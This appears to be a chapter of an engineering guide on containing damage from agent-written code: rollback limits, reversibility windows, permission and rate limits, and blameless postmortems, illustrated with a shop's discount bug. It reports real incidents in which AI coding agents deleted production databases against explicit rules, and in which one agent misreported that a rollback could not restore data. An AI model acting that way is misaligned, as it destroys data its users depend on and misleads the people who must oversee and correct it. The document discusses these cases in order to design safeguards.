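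Research on agents that run services supports starting with a short list of permitted actions. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey, considers the evidence strongest for Narya, a system that predicts failures and chooses among a few preventive actions. Narya's results come from 15 months in production. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) separates actions with well-tested rollback paths from riskier ones, such as changes to database structure and permanent configuration edits.

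*SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for responding to security incidents, applies this strictly. Its agent may take only reversible actions on its own, and must write a script to reverse each one. It first tries each action on a simulated copy of the network, to avoid mistakes such as disconnecting the only server that others need. This is a good model for the shop, but the agent could misunderstand its own action and write a reversal that fails, so the shop should also run the reversal script on the copy.

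Such precautions seem to be rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Some of these mechanisms only restore the agent's own memory or compensate for a half-finished task. Even fewer works have one that can reverse an effect outside the agent, such as a payment, and rollback cannot undo some effects at all.

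*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) reports better results from agents that repair networks. Fixed rules check every plan before the agent carries it out, and several separate model runs must agree on critical decisions. No action affected more of the network than predicted, and the system rolled back every failed attempt in time. The fixed rules are probably the stronger protection, because runs of the same model can share a mistake.

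When fixing forward, the shop should be particularly careful if the agent that wrote the fault also writes the patch, because the patch may repeat the misreading. The person who asked for the discount can check the patch against the price rule in a minute, much faster than reading the code.

Palcuie also worries that engineers will lose the skill to handle incidents that agents can't. Junior engineers learn on the easy incidents, and those are the first ones agents take over. At one weekly rehearsal each month, the shop could switch off the agent and have an engineer who hasn't recently done a rollback by hand carry one out.

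## Damage that a rollback cannot repair

A rollback changes which code runs next. It doesn't restore a deleted record, recall an email or return a payment. The shop can fully correct such an effect only if:

D + R < W

D is the time from the first harmful effect until someone recognizes the fault. R is the time the shop then needs to reverse the effect, and W is how long the effect stays reversible.

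Suppose a faulty change charges 100 customers an hour twice. The payment provider collects the money six hours after each charge, and until then the shop can cancel the charge at no cost. If the shop notices after seven hours and takes another hour to respond, it can cancel 600 of the 800 extra charges. The provider has already collected the 200 oldest, so those customers have to wait for a refund. In general, if a fault causes k harmful effects an hour and D + R is longer than W, the number that the shop can no longer reverse is:

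k × (D + R − W)

If the provider can pause collection, the engineer should request a pause as soon as the alarm looks real, before looking for the cause. A pause after seven hours would have left 100 customers waiting for refunds instead of 200.

### How long different effects stay reversible

The windows in this table are typical of a shop like this one, but they depend on its contracts and settings.

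| Effect | How long the shop can reverse it | What it can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | Until the last backup containing the data expires | Rebuild some of it from emails and payment records |
| Corrupted data | Until the last correct copy expires | Recalculate the values, if the original inputs survive |
| Payment | Until the provider collects the money | Send a refund, or ask for the missing amount |
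| Sent message | Not at all, unless the shop delays sending | Send a correction |
| Leaked secret | Not at all, once someone may have copied it | Replace the secret and check whether anyone used it |
| Installed mobile app | Not at all | Publish a new version and wait for customers to update |
| Parcel | Until it leaves the warehouse | Ask the customer to send it back |

Replacing a leaked secret works well for the payment provider's key, because the new key makes the old one useless, but it doesn't work for a customer's home address. Speed still matters after a leak, because a thief can use the key until it is replaced.

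Mobile apps are slow to correct because customers decide when to update. Suppose 100,000 people install a faulty version of the shop's app, and each week half of those who still have it update. After four weeks, 6,250 phones still run the faulty version. The shop can turn off the broken feature with a flag that the app downloads when it starts, unless the app crashes before downloading it.

Other physical effects can leave very little time to act. If the shop sold frozen food and a faulty change switched off a freezer, the food would thaw in a few hours. Turning the freezer back on the next day would not make the food safe to sell.

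### Repairing the wrong discounts

The silent discount fault affects about 173 orders a day on a 5% canary and 3,456 at full release. If the shop checked live orders against the price rule, it would catch the fault within minutes. If it checked the rule only in its nightly reconciliation, it would not find the fault until the 2:00 a.m. report.

A four-hour canary starts at 10:00 and produces about 29 wrong orders. Nothing raises an alarm, so at 14:00 the shop releases the change to everyone. By the time the reconciliation report comes out, there are 1,757 wrong orders. If nobody reads the report until 8:00 the next morning, there are 2,621, and they have cost the shop about $12,300.

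Rolling back or fixing forward at 8:00 prevents new errors but doesn't correct those 2,621 orders. Each order also had several effects, and the shop had a different amount of time to correct each one easily. The customer received a confirmation email within seconds, and the payment provider collected the money after six hours. The month's accounts stay open until the end of the month, so they are still easy to correct.

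Restoring last night's database would be a bad way to repair the orders. The shop has taken 158,400 orders since the canary began, and going back to a copy from before then would remove all of them to correct fewer than 2%. It has to repair the wrong orders individually:

1. Find them. The version number narrows the search, but 49 out of 50 orders from the faulty version are correct. A program has to recalculate every discount from the independently written price rule.
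2. Find the copies. The accounts, the tax records, the loyalty points and the refund calculator may all have used the wrong discount.
3. Calculate the correction for each order, and have a person check a sample.
4. Apply the corrections to 20 orders first, then to the rest.
5. Run the reconciliation again to confirm that the gap has closed.
6. Tell customers what happened, if it affects them.

For the fourth step, the shop should use correcting transactions, which are new entries that offset the wrong ones without erasing them. The shop will probably let customers keep the $4.70, since the mistake was its own. The correcting transaction moves $4.70 from the cost of the promotion to a separate account for goodwill. The customer's total stays at $47.30, and the promotion's figures become accurate. If the correction is wrong, the shop can still see the original entry and try again.

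The repair program also has to be safe to run twice. Suppose the fault had overcharged customers instead, and the program crashed after refunding 1,000 of the 2,621. If someone restarted it, those 1,000 would get a second refund. Giving each refund a fixed ID based on the order prevents this, because the payment provider can reject an ID it has already processed.

Customers who paid too much should get their money back without having to complain. Those who paid too little need only a short message saying that the discount was a mistake and that they can keep it. Without that message, a customer who places the same order next week may think the shop has overcharged them.

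If the shop finds the fault only after three weeks, it has 72,576 wrong orders and has lost about $341,000. By then it may also have closed a month's accounts and filed a tax return based on them. If the fault had overcharged people, some would have left without ordering. They wouldn't appear in the orders table, so no repair program could find them.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

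Quick detection doesn't help much if the response is slow. On November 12, 2026, engineers at Microsoft got an alarm at about the time customers began to lose access to their email. The outage still lasted almost 24 hours.

The cause dated from July, when Microsoft updated the gateway servers that pass users' connections to Exchange Online, its email system, and to other parts of Microsoft 365. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), which draws on the company's preliminary report, reports that the update fixed an earlier problem. Microsoft released the update in stages over several weeks and saw nothing wrong, and it then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

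Microsoft blamed its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug that appeared only under heavy load, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. Processes on a server competed for the same lock, which lets one process at a time use a shared resource, and work piled up until the server ran out of processor time and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft's load tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores.

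In its final account, Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the company names three conditions that set off the defect together:

- Planned maintenance had reduced the number of working servers.
- Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, had moved to the gateways that Exchange Online used.
- North American traffic was at its daily peak.

Microsoft considers this combination normal, and without the defect the servers would have handled the traffic. The preliminary report had put the missing capacity at nearly 14%. With 14% of servers gone, each remaining server carries about 16% more traffic before the Teams traffic arrives.

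When a server stopped responding, the system moved its traffic to healthy ones, which made them more likely to fail too. If a share u of the servers is down and users keep trying, the load on each remaining server is:

load = normal load / (1 − u)

When half the servers are down, the load on the rest doubles. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding, which would mean five times the normal load on the rest. Microsoft had divided its servers into separate groups to contain this kind of failure, but another fault let the overload spread from group to group.

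Engineers took three hours to establish that missing servers, rather than extra traffic, were causing the overload. Restarting servers didn't help, because the waiting traffic overwhelmed each one as it came back. Microsoft had not built its automatic recovery for a failure this broad. The impact lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, from 16:20 UTC on November 12 to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, which summarizes the final report. Severity varied by region, and some customers recovered sooner. Redmond (2026) writes in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* that his own email returned after nearly 18 hours. A complete outage of 23 hours and 50 minutes would use 33 months of the shop's error budget.

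Microsoft had staged releases, feature flags and rollback, but none of them could end the outage quickly. The defect got through the staged release because the three conditions didn't coincide during it. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, wrote that the company's usual ways of reverting a change were too slow for a defect several months old. In the same three months, the shop would have released about 10,800 other changes, leaving almost no chance of a clean revert.

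Engineers eventually fixed forward by writing a new update that returned the affected Windows code to its earlier behavior.

Microsoft said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents had caused the outage, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026). The outage exposed limits of rollback that apply to all code, including code written by agents.

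Delayed emails could still arrive, but no later fix could restore the working day that courts, airlines and healthcare services lost without access. Giret (2026), in *Microsoft Declared "Code Red" Alert After Historic Service Outage*, reports that Microsoft plans changes so it can deal with major outages within an hour. That would be a great improvement, but this overload spread so fast that many customers would still have lost access within the hour.

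Better load tests might have prevented the outage. The shop should test on the same kinds of server it uses in production, including the newest, and with some servers switched off. It should also let an overloaded server refuse some requests so that it can keep serving the rest. A server that accepts every request may crash and pass its whole load to the next.

### Databases deleted in seconds

In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been working on a routine task. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

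When the founder, Jer Crane, asked why, the agent replied that it had decided to delete the data to fix a mismatch in login credentials. It also listed the safety rules it had broken, which reportedly included a ban on destructive actions without explicit permission. Crane first said three months of reservations were gone, but the company recovered its data two days later.

The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for any engineer to read an alarm and respond. PocketOS could reverse it only if a copy of the data still existed somewhere. The agent's rules didn't prevent the deletion because they were only instructions, and the agent had the access it needed to break them.

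Jason Lemkin, a software investor, described a similar incident in July 2025. He had told the coding agent on Replit, a service for building and running apps, to make no more changes without his permission. The agent deleted his production database anyway, then told him that a rollback couldn't restore it. Lemkin tried one, and it worked. The person responding to a deletion should therefore check the backups instead of relying on the agent's account of what can be restored.

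Both agents acted directly on live systems instead of shipping code, so there was no change to review and no canary release to stop. But agent-written code can delete data just as quickly once it runs.

Suppose the shop has 2 million customer accounts and asks an agent for a program that deletes those unused for three years, which it expects to be about 60,000. The agent's code treats a missing login date as a very old one, and 1.2 million accounts have no date because the shop only recently began recording login dates. The tests pass because all the test accounts have dates. At 1,000 accounts a second, the program deletes all 1.2 million in 20 minutes.

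A 5% canary doesn't protect the shop here, because the program isn't responding to customers' requests. It runs once, on the whole database.

### Limits the shop needs before release

In the formula k × (D + R − W), D may be weeks for a silent fault, and no alarm can make it reliably short. The shop can still limit the damage by reducing k, the rate of harmful effects, or lengthening W, the time in which it can reverse them. Both protections have to be in place before the fault appears.

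Lonkar also points out that restoring a self-modifying agent's earlier configuration doesn't undo what the agent has already done elsewhere. His proposal includes required approvals and fixed limits on permissions, network access and resource use, and a good test score can't make up for violating any of them. He would let a trained classifier help sort cases, but not serve as the only safeguard where a violation is unacceptable.

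Narrow permissions come first because they can reduce k to zero. The order service needs to read and add orders but not to delete the orders table, so its database account shouldn't allow that. The limit has to be in the database, where neither the service nor the agent that writes its code can change it.

The cleanup program needs to remove accounts, so permissions alone won't stop it from removing the wrong ones. Delayed deletion gives the shop time to notice a mistake. The program marks an account as deleted and hides it, and a separate program with its own permissions erases the data 45 days later. Until then, the shop can restore all 1.2 million accounts by removing the marks. The shop chose 45 days because its slowest check, the monthly financial accounts, can take a month to reveal a fault, and it wants two weeks to respond. Some requests to erase personal data may need a shorter delay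 to comply with privacy laws.

Backups can restore data that a fault overwrites or deletes. They should be in a separate account that no agent or production service can write to, or one mistake could delete both the database and its backups. A live second copy of the database isn't a substitute, because it repeats a deletion within seconds.

The shop also has to keep backups long enough. If it keeps 14 daily backups and discovers after three weeks that a change has been corrupting addresses, every backup contains wrong addresses. Keeping one backup a week for three months would solve this with about 13 more copies.

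A backup is useful only if the shop can restore it. Once a month, an engineer should restore one to a separate server, compare the number of orders and their total value with the originals, and time the process. If the restoration takes ten hours, R is at least ten hours for any fault that needs a full restoration. A nightly backup can be a day old, so the shop could lose up to 172,800 orders by restoring it. To reduce that loss, databases can usually keep a log of every change, which the shop can replay up to the moment before the fault.

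If the program must be able to cause the effect, limits on amounts and rates reduce k. Suppose the shop normally makes 50 refunds an hour, averaging $40. It could allow at most 200 an hour and require approval for any refund above $500. A fault that refunded every order would then cost about $8,000 an hour at the average amount. Without the limit, 7,200 refunds an hour would cost $288,000.

The shop might limit the cleanup program to 5,000 deletions an hour. The intended 60,000 deletions would then take 12 hours, which is fine because nobody is waiting for them. If customers complain that they can't log in and the shop stops the program after three hours, the program will have deleted 15,000 accounts instead of 1.2 million.

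The shop can limit messages similarly by sending a mass email to 100 customers first and the rest an hour later. Such limits work best against harm that is unusually large or fast. They would not stop the discount fault, because a $4.70 discount is an ordinary amount and the number of discounts barely rises.

Some steps can't usefully be delayed or limited, so a person should approve them. These include permanently erasing data, removing an old database column at the end of a staged change, and publishing a mobile app. The person needs to see the expected effect as well as the code. A reviewer might easily miss how the cleanup program treats missing dates, but would probably stop at a message that it will remove 1.2 million accounts when the ticket listed an expected 60,000.

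### Do these limits slow agents down?

Approvals and narrow permissions slow agents down somewhat, and companies use agents partly for their speed. But few changes include an irreversible step, so the overall slowdown is much smaller than the number of changes suggests.

Suppose two changes in 100 need a person's approval. At 120 changes a day, that averages 2.4 approvals, which take 24 minutes in total if each takes ten. Even if an approval takes two hours to arrive, the other 117 or 118 changes don't wait for it. Delayed deletion and backups require storage and some engineering work, but they don't hold up releases.

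An agent with narrow permissions has to stop more often, because it sometimes needs access it doesn't have. At PocketOS, an agent without permission to delete the database would have had to stop and ask about the credentials. If this happened once a week and took an hour each time, the agent would lose 52 hours a year, which is longer than the outage. But an hour of waiting does less harm than an hour of outage, because other agents can keep working and customers don't notice. During the outage, the car rental companies couldn't reach their bookings.

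The objection is stronger when a company requires approval for everything. A person who receives 120 requests a day will soon approve them without reading them, so the company gets the delay without much protection. A refund limit so low that the shop raises it during every sale has the same problem. The shop should review its limits every few months and stop requiring approval for steps it has since made reversible, so that people can concentrate on the remaining requests.

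Reversible steps can also let agents work faster. Once the shop has set up and tested delayed deletion, an agent can run a cleanup at night without waiting for a person, because the shop has 45 days to find a mistake. Only the final erasure still needs approval.

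## Writing a blameless postmortem when an agent wrote the code

Companies often add limits like these after something goes wrong, so they need an accurate account of what happened. Software teams write that account as a blameless postmortem. The blameless approach began in healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can be fatal, according to Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter from the company's first book on reliability.

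John Allspaw explained the reasoning in 2012, when he worked at the online marketplace Etsy. *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, now on his site Kitchen Soap, describes a cycle that starts when a company punishes an engineer for a mistake. Other engineers then keep quiet about what they do and see, so managers know less about how people really work. Dangerous conditions stay hidden, someone makes another mistake, and the company punishes that person too.

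To avoid this, Etsy let engineers involved in an accident describe what they did, saw and assumed, without fear of punishment. What an engineer did made sense to them at the time, and if the team doesn't find out why, it will probably make sense to the next engineer too.

Google is confident that postmortems have reduced its outages, but it gives no comparison with teams that don't write them. It advises teams to decide in advance which incidents need a postmortem. Its own list includes visible downtime, any data loss, an engineer stepping in to roll back a release, a slow resolution and a monitoring failure.

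The shop releases about 1.2 faulty changes a day, or 36 a month. At six hours per postmortem, covering them all would take 216 hours a month, so the shop needs to write fewer. A program could record each canary rollback, and people could write a full postmortem only when a fault reaches all customers, destroys data, or is noticed by a person before any alarm goes off. That last condition would cover most silent faults.

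### Who still needs protection

The argument about fear still applies to the people who wrote the ticket, set the agent's permissions, approved the change and answered the alarm, even though the agent has no job to lose. The agent trace doesn't show that the reviewer had 14 other changes to read that afternoon, or that the engineer on call had stopped trusting an alarm after a week of false ones. The team will learn these things only if people feel safe mentioning them.

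Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, gave this kind of account after Claude Code destroyed his website's production systems, including a database with years of course data. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* that, because of a setup mistake on Grigorev's new laptop, the automation failed to distinguish what was real from what was safe to delete. Grigorev also wrote that he had relied too much on the agent, and that letting it make and execute changes from start to finish had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. Both details suggest remedies, but an engineer who feared dismissal might have left them out and truthfully said only that the AI deleted the database.

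Concluding that "the AI did it" ends an inquiry as early as concluding "human error" does. Allspaw asks teams to look for the "second story", meaning the circumstances that made an error possible. For the wrong discount, the first story is that the agent misread the ticket. The second story includes a ticket that never defined "worth $50", a test that the same agent wrote from the same misreading, and a canary that nobody had connected to the price rule. Teams may be especially tempted to stop at the first story when an agent wrote the code, because nobody in the meeting will object to blaming it.

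### Evidence to keep before an incident

An investigator can't recover most of the evidence about an agent's work afterwards unless the company saved it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) groups the useful information into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* also notes that developers may hold information that other investigators can't get. For the shop, the list would be:

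| Evidence | What it helps the team find out |
|---|---|
| The ticket and the agent's instructions, word for word | Whether somebody asked for this behavior |
| Versions and settings of the model and tools | Whether the team can repeat the run |
| Copies of the documents the agent retrieved | Whether the agent relied on something outdated |
| The agent trace, with the account the agent used | What the agent did, and with whose permissions |
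| The agent's tests and their results | Whether the tests shared the mistake |
| Reviews and approvals | What people saw before the release |
| Times of each release stage | Which customers got the faulty version |

The trace needs the full details of each tool call. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that an incident can come from a malfunctioning tool, the wrong choice of tool, wrong inputs, or the right calls in the wrong order. If the log contained only "searched the wiki", a reviewer couldn't tell which of these had happened.

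The shop should save copies of documents instead of links, because someone may correct a linked page before the investigation starts. It should keep everything for at least a year, because Microsoft's dormant defect was in production for over three months before it caused an outage. If each change produces 5 megabytes of evidence, a year's 43,800 changes need about 220 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Traces can contain customers' data or passwords, so the shop should remove what it can of these and restrict access to the rest. Agents shouldn't be able to edit the archive.

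### Testing an explanation by rerunning the task

When engineers ask an agent why it wrote the code as it did, its answer is weak evidence. The original session has usually ended, and a new one can read the code and the trace and produce a plausible reason, but it has no separate memory of the first run. If an engineer asks whether an old delivery policy misled it, the agent may just agree. The agent on Replit was wrong even about whether a rollback would work, which is much easier to check than a reason.

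Reading the trace is better, but it can't show whether an event caused the failure or merely happened in the same run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) raises this objection to the common practice of having a person or a model label finished runs. It cites an earlier study of 150 traces in which verification failures were frequent even in successful runs. So an agent that skipped a check and then wrote faulty code might have written the same code even if it had done the check.

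The team can test a suspected cause by changing it and running the task again. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, the same agent should continue from the same restored state, with a history that differs only in the suspected cause.

Suppose the shop has two explanations for the wrong discount. One is the ambiguous ticket. The other is an old policy on free delivery that the agent retrieved, in which the value of a basket did include postage. The shop runs the task 20 times in each of three versions:

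| What the agent receives | Runs with the wrong discount |
|---|---|
| The original ticket and documents | 14 of 20 |
| The same, without the old policy | 13 of 20 |
| The original documents and a ticket that says delivery doesn't count | 1 of 20 |

The effect of a suspected cause is:

effect = share of wrong runs with the original context − share of wrong runs with the altered context

The effect of the ticket's wording is 70% − 5%, or 65 percentage points. The effect of the policy is 5 points, but with only 20 runs of each version, chance can easily produce a difference of 15 points. The ticket was clearly a cause, and the policy might still have contributed a little. The shop would need about 90 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 20 points.

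Running the original version again is essential because agents don't do the same thing every time. An engineer who removed the policy and ran the task once would have a 35% chance of getting correct code, and might then blame the policy by mistake. *ReplayRCA* (2026) includes this comparison, which it calls a placebo. It restores the environment to the moment before a suspect action, replaces the action and lets the agent continue, then repeats the process with the agent's original action.

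If the original ticket had led to the wrong discount in only one run out of 20, the fault would have been mostly bad luck. Rewriting the ticket could prevent little, and the shop should put its effort into a check that catches the mistake.

For a long task, the team can test one decision instead of the whole run. To find which step caused a failure, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) repeats a single step many times and measures how the outcomes shift. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps all the earlier steps fixed and edits only what the model sees at one decision. The shop could test the step where the agent worked out what "$50" included.

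A rerun may differ from the original run in ways nobody recorded. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines how randomness and hidden state affect which reconstructed runs are good enough to analyze. The shop can restore its source code exactly, but the company that supplies the model may change or retire it, so the team should do the reruns within days. It should also do them on a system without access to production. A rerun can't show why people left the price rule out of the canary, so the team has to ask those people.

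### Amazon's incidents and the dispute over their cause

In December 2025, a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their costs went down in one region of mainland China. The *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The resulting outage lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's account of the report, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

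Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and argued that any tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. According to Engadget, the company also said Kiro asks for authorization by default but that the employee had broader permissions than expected.

The two accounts are compatible, since an agent can make a destructive choice while using permissions it shouldn't have had. But someone who sees the agent's choice as the cause will want tighter control of agents, such as approval before they delete anything, while someone who sees the permissions as the cause will narrow them for everyone. Amazon added several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. "User error" is a first story in Allspaw's terms, but peer review addresses the second story.

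The dispute over Amazon's incidents in March 2026 is harder to settle. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents in one week. In one, customers couldn't check out for six hours. An internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted that reference before staff met to discuss them. The *Financial Times* had seen both versions.

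Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said its systems had let the error affect more than it should have.

Other details come from internal documents that Business Insider described and NDTV repeated. Amazon's AI assistant, Q, helped trigger a disruption on March 2 that led to 120,000 lost orders. On March 5, the site lost 6.3 million orders after someone released a change without following the formal documentation and approval process.

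Each explanation leads to a different remedy:

| Explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|
| AI-assisted changes are riskier | Senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by junior ones |
| An engineer followed advice from an old wiki page | Correct the page and update the guidance |
| One error could spread too far | Limit how much any single change can affect |
| A change skipped the approval process | Block every release that has no recorded approval |

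According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon would require senior approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies this. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats the rule as fact and recommends a similar one to other companies. By Amazon's account, the AI in the wiki incident gave advice but didn't write the code. If that is right, the engineer might not have labeled the change as AI-assisted, and the rule could easily have missed it.

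Correcting the wiki page is also a weak remedy by itself. If the shop has 2,000 wiki pages and a tenth are out of date, correcting one leaves 199 that could mislead an agent or a person. The shop would do better to stop agents from retrieving any page that nobody has confirmed in the past year.

The remedies in the last two rows of the table don't depend on who wrote the code, so they are the safest choice while the cause is in dispute. Amazon reportedly took a similar approach. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes three months of stricter reviews and more documentation for changes to about 335 critical systems. NDTV adds that two people had to review each change.

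Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, warns that blaming every outage on a language model hides the specific mechanism, and gives Amazon's October 2025 cloud outage as an example. But denying that AI wrote the code can also hide what went wrong. According to *Epistemological Debt* (2026), Amazon made Kiro its recommended tool and closed off support for alternatives, but added process gates only after the incidents. A postmortem should examine why the gates weren't there earlier, whoever wrote the code.

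Outsiders can't tell whether the deleted reference was a finding Amazon wanted to hide or a guess its author couldn't support. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to play down the tool's role, and the newspaper's sources may have known only part of what happened. Records of who or what wrote each change would settle much of the argument. A postmortem should also keep any suspected cause that the team later rejects, and say why they rejected it.

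### Ranking the remedies

To compare remedies, the team can ask what would happen if an agent made exactly the same mistake tomorrow. From strongest to weakest, the options for the wrong discount are:

| Remedy | At the shop | If an agent misreads a ticket again |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the permission | Only the pricing team can edit the discount rules | The agent can't put its misreading into the rules |
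| Add an automatic check | The price rule runs on stored orders before every release | The release stops |
| Add a signal | The price rule runs on live orders | Some customers get a wrong price before the alarm |
| Change the agent's instructions | The instructions define the value of a basket | The agent may follow them or not |

Removing a permission is the strongest remedy because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the mistake. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a catalog of 199 agent incidents, attributes 27 of them to unchecked authority, meaning cases where a human process would have required a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope. But the pricing team now has to write the rules itself, so the shop should reserve this remedy for the riskiest work.

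Google has published two chapters titled *Postmortem Culture*. The second, from a later workbook, describes a maintenance program that received an empty list of machines, treated it as "no filter", and erased the disks of every machine in one of Google's networks. Engineers spent weeks adding checks to the program. When Google had a similar incident three years later, those checks greatly reduced its size and speed.

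In the same chapter, Google says that changing people's behavior is less reliable than changing systems, and quotes the engineer Dan Milstein: "Let's plan for a future where we're all as stupid as we are today." This applies at least as well to agents. Suppose the shop's agents would misread prices 12 times a year. A new instruction that prevents three-quarters of these mistakes would still let through three a year. A check that catches 95% of them, without the instruction, would let through one every 20 months. With both, if they fail independently, one would get through about every seven years.

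Instructions are therefore still worth changing, especially as it takes only a few minutes. But an edit meant to prevent one mistake can cause others, so it needs a canary release too. Anthropic found this when its instruction to write shorter answers made Claude Code worse.

### Searching for the same mistake elsewhere

An engineer who spends a morning repairing thousands of orders will remember it and probably warn colleagues, but filing a postmortem doesn't change an agent's underlying model. The lesson will be available in the agent's later sessions only if someone adds it to the instructions or the agent happens to retrieve the postmortem. If the team added a lesson after every incident, the list would soon be so long that agents might overlook parts of it.

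The agent may also have made the mistake in several places before anyone found it. When a person misreads a policy, the team can check what else that person worked on, but an agent may have worked on everything. Other agents may have made the same mistake, as in Ron and colleagues' experiment, so the search should cover their changes too.

The shop can run its price rule against the web checkout, the phone app and the refund calculator. It can also search the saved traces for tickets that mention a minimum basket value or for runs that retrieved the old delivery policy. In 60 days, the shop releases 7,200 changes. If 3% involve prices, a person reading all 216 at ten minutes each would need 36 hours. If an agent first narrows them to 30, the reading takes five hours.

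The agent doing the search may make the same misreading, so it needs the price rule as well as the ticket. The shop should also leave the original faulty change among the 216, because a search that doesn't flag it has probably missed others.

### A postmortem of the wrong discount

Wu looks for a trigger that started the failure, an amplifier that spread it and a concealer that hid it. Looking for the concealer is particularly useful for silent faults, because teams tend to explain why a fault happened but not why nobody saw it. Wu completes the analysis before making any fix, but the shop loses money while the fault runs, so it should save the evidence and patch the code first.

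Suppose the shop found the fault through its nightly reconciliation. The postmortem could be as short as this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, June 1, 15:10 | A product manager asks for 10% off baskets "worth $50 or more" |
| 16:40 | A reviewer approves the agent's change, which has passed all its tests |
| Tuesday, June 2, 10:00 | The canary starts with 5% of traffic |
| 14:00 | The change reaches all customers |
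| Wednesday, June 3, 02:00 | The reconciliation report shows about $8,300 in excess discounts |
| 08:00 | A finance analyst reads the report and calls the engineer on call |
| 08:25 | The product manager confirms that delivery shouldn't count |
| 10:00 | A patch reaches all customers |

About 2,900 orders got a discount they shouldn't have, which cost the shop about $13,600. No customer paid too much.

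The trigger was a ticket that didn't say whether delivery counted. In reruns, the agent made the mistake 14 times out of 20 with the original wording and once with clearer wording. The release process spread the fault because it advanced the canary based only on error rates and delays. The agent's test hid the fault because it expected the wrong discount. The reviewer had 14 other changes to read that afternoon, saw a passing test for the $50 limit, and couldn't have learned from the ticket that the test was wrong.

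The shop took 22 hours to recognize the fault. For six of those hours, the answer was in a report that nobody had opened. A price rule on live orders would have raised an alarm about eight minutes into the canary, on average.

By 15:00 on June 3, the finance team had added correcting entries for 20 orders, checked them, and then corrected the rest. The next reconciliation showed no gap. The shop told customers they could keep the discount. A search of 216 pricing changes found the same misreading in the refund calculator, and the checkout team patched it on June 4.

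| Remedy | Owner | Due | Test on July 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let only the pricing team edit discount rules | Head of pricing | June 19 | An agent's account tries to edit a rule and fails |
| Run the price rule on 1,000 stored orders before each release | Checkout lead | June 12 | The check rejects the original faulty change |
| Run the price rule on live orders | Monitoring lead | June 8 | An invented order with a wrong discount alerts the engineer on call |
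| Define basket value in the agents' instructions | Agent tools lead | June 4 | The original ticket gives wrong code in at most 1 of 20 runs |

Each remedy has one owner and a result that someone can verify, as Google recommends. "Improve price testing" would have neither. Testing each remedy on July 1 gives the owners time to finish and shows whether the remedy works, which closing a ticket doesn't prove. The shop should publish the postmortem within about a week. In Google's example of a bad postmortem, the team took four months to publish, and the incident recurred in the meantime.

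An agent can assemble the timeline from the logs. The people involved should write the parts about what they knew and expected, because no log contains that.

### Who remains accountable

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes letting agents do much of the review while a person makes the final decision to merge. It also proposes tying each AI classification to the person who authorized it. The paper warns that responsibility becomes hard to assign when a confident but misleading AI report persuades a reviewer to approve a fault. Following earlier work, it calls this the "problem of many hands".

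Putting a person's name on every change shows whom to ask, but that person may have had little control. The shop's 120 daily changes would take five people a full day to read. If one reviewer had to approve them all and took the blame for every fault, the shop would punish the person least able to change the workload. Reviewers would also learn to say as little as possible in postmortems.

It makes more sense to hold people accountable for what they control. The product manager is accountable for what the discount was supposed to do, and the reviewer for an honest account of what the review covered. The shop owes its customers correct prices. The team that runs the order service has to repair the damage and finish the remedies, because an agent can't refund a customer or make sure that a remedy works by July 1. Managers decide how many changes agents may release and how many people review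 them, so they are accountable for that ratio and for any decision to release changes without human review.

Amazon's engineering leaders take a similar view in a memo to staff, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), which recommends judging engineers by long-term outcomes rather than by how much they use AI. According to the memo, outcomes can take a long time to appear and are hard to separate from other trends. Under that standard, an engineer can't excuse a bad outcome by blaming the agent. But if outcomes affect pay, engineers again have a reason to hide their part in a failure. Managers can reduce that risk by rewarding people for useful postmortems and finished remedies, as Google does, and by not using their admissions in a postmortem against them.

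Allspaw still distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable behavior, and he wants the engineers who do the work to help decide which is which. At the shop, it would be acceptable to approve a change with a wrong but plausible test, but not to delete an agent trace to hide the approval.
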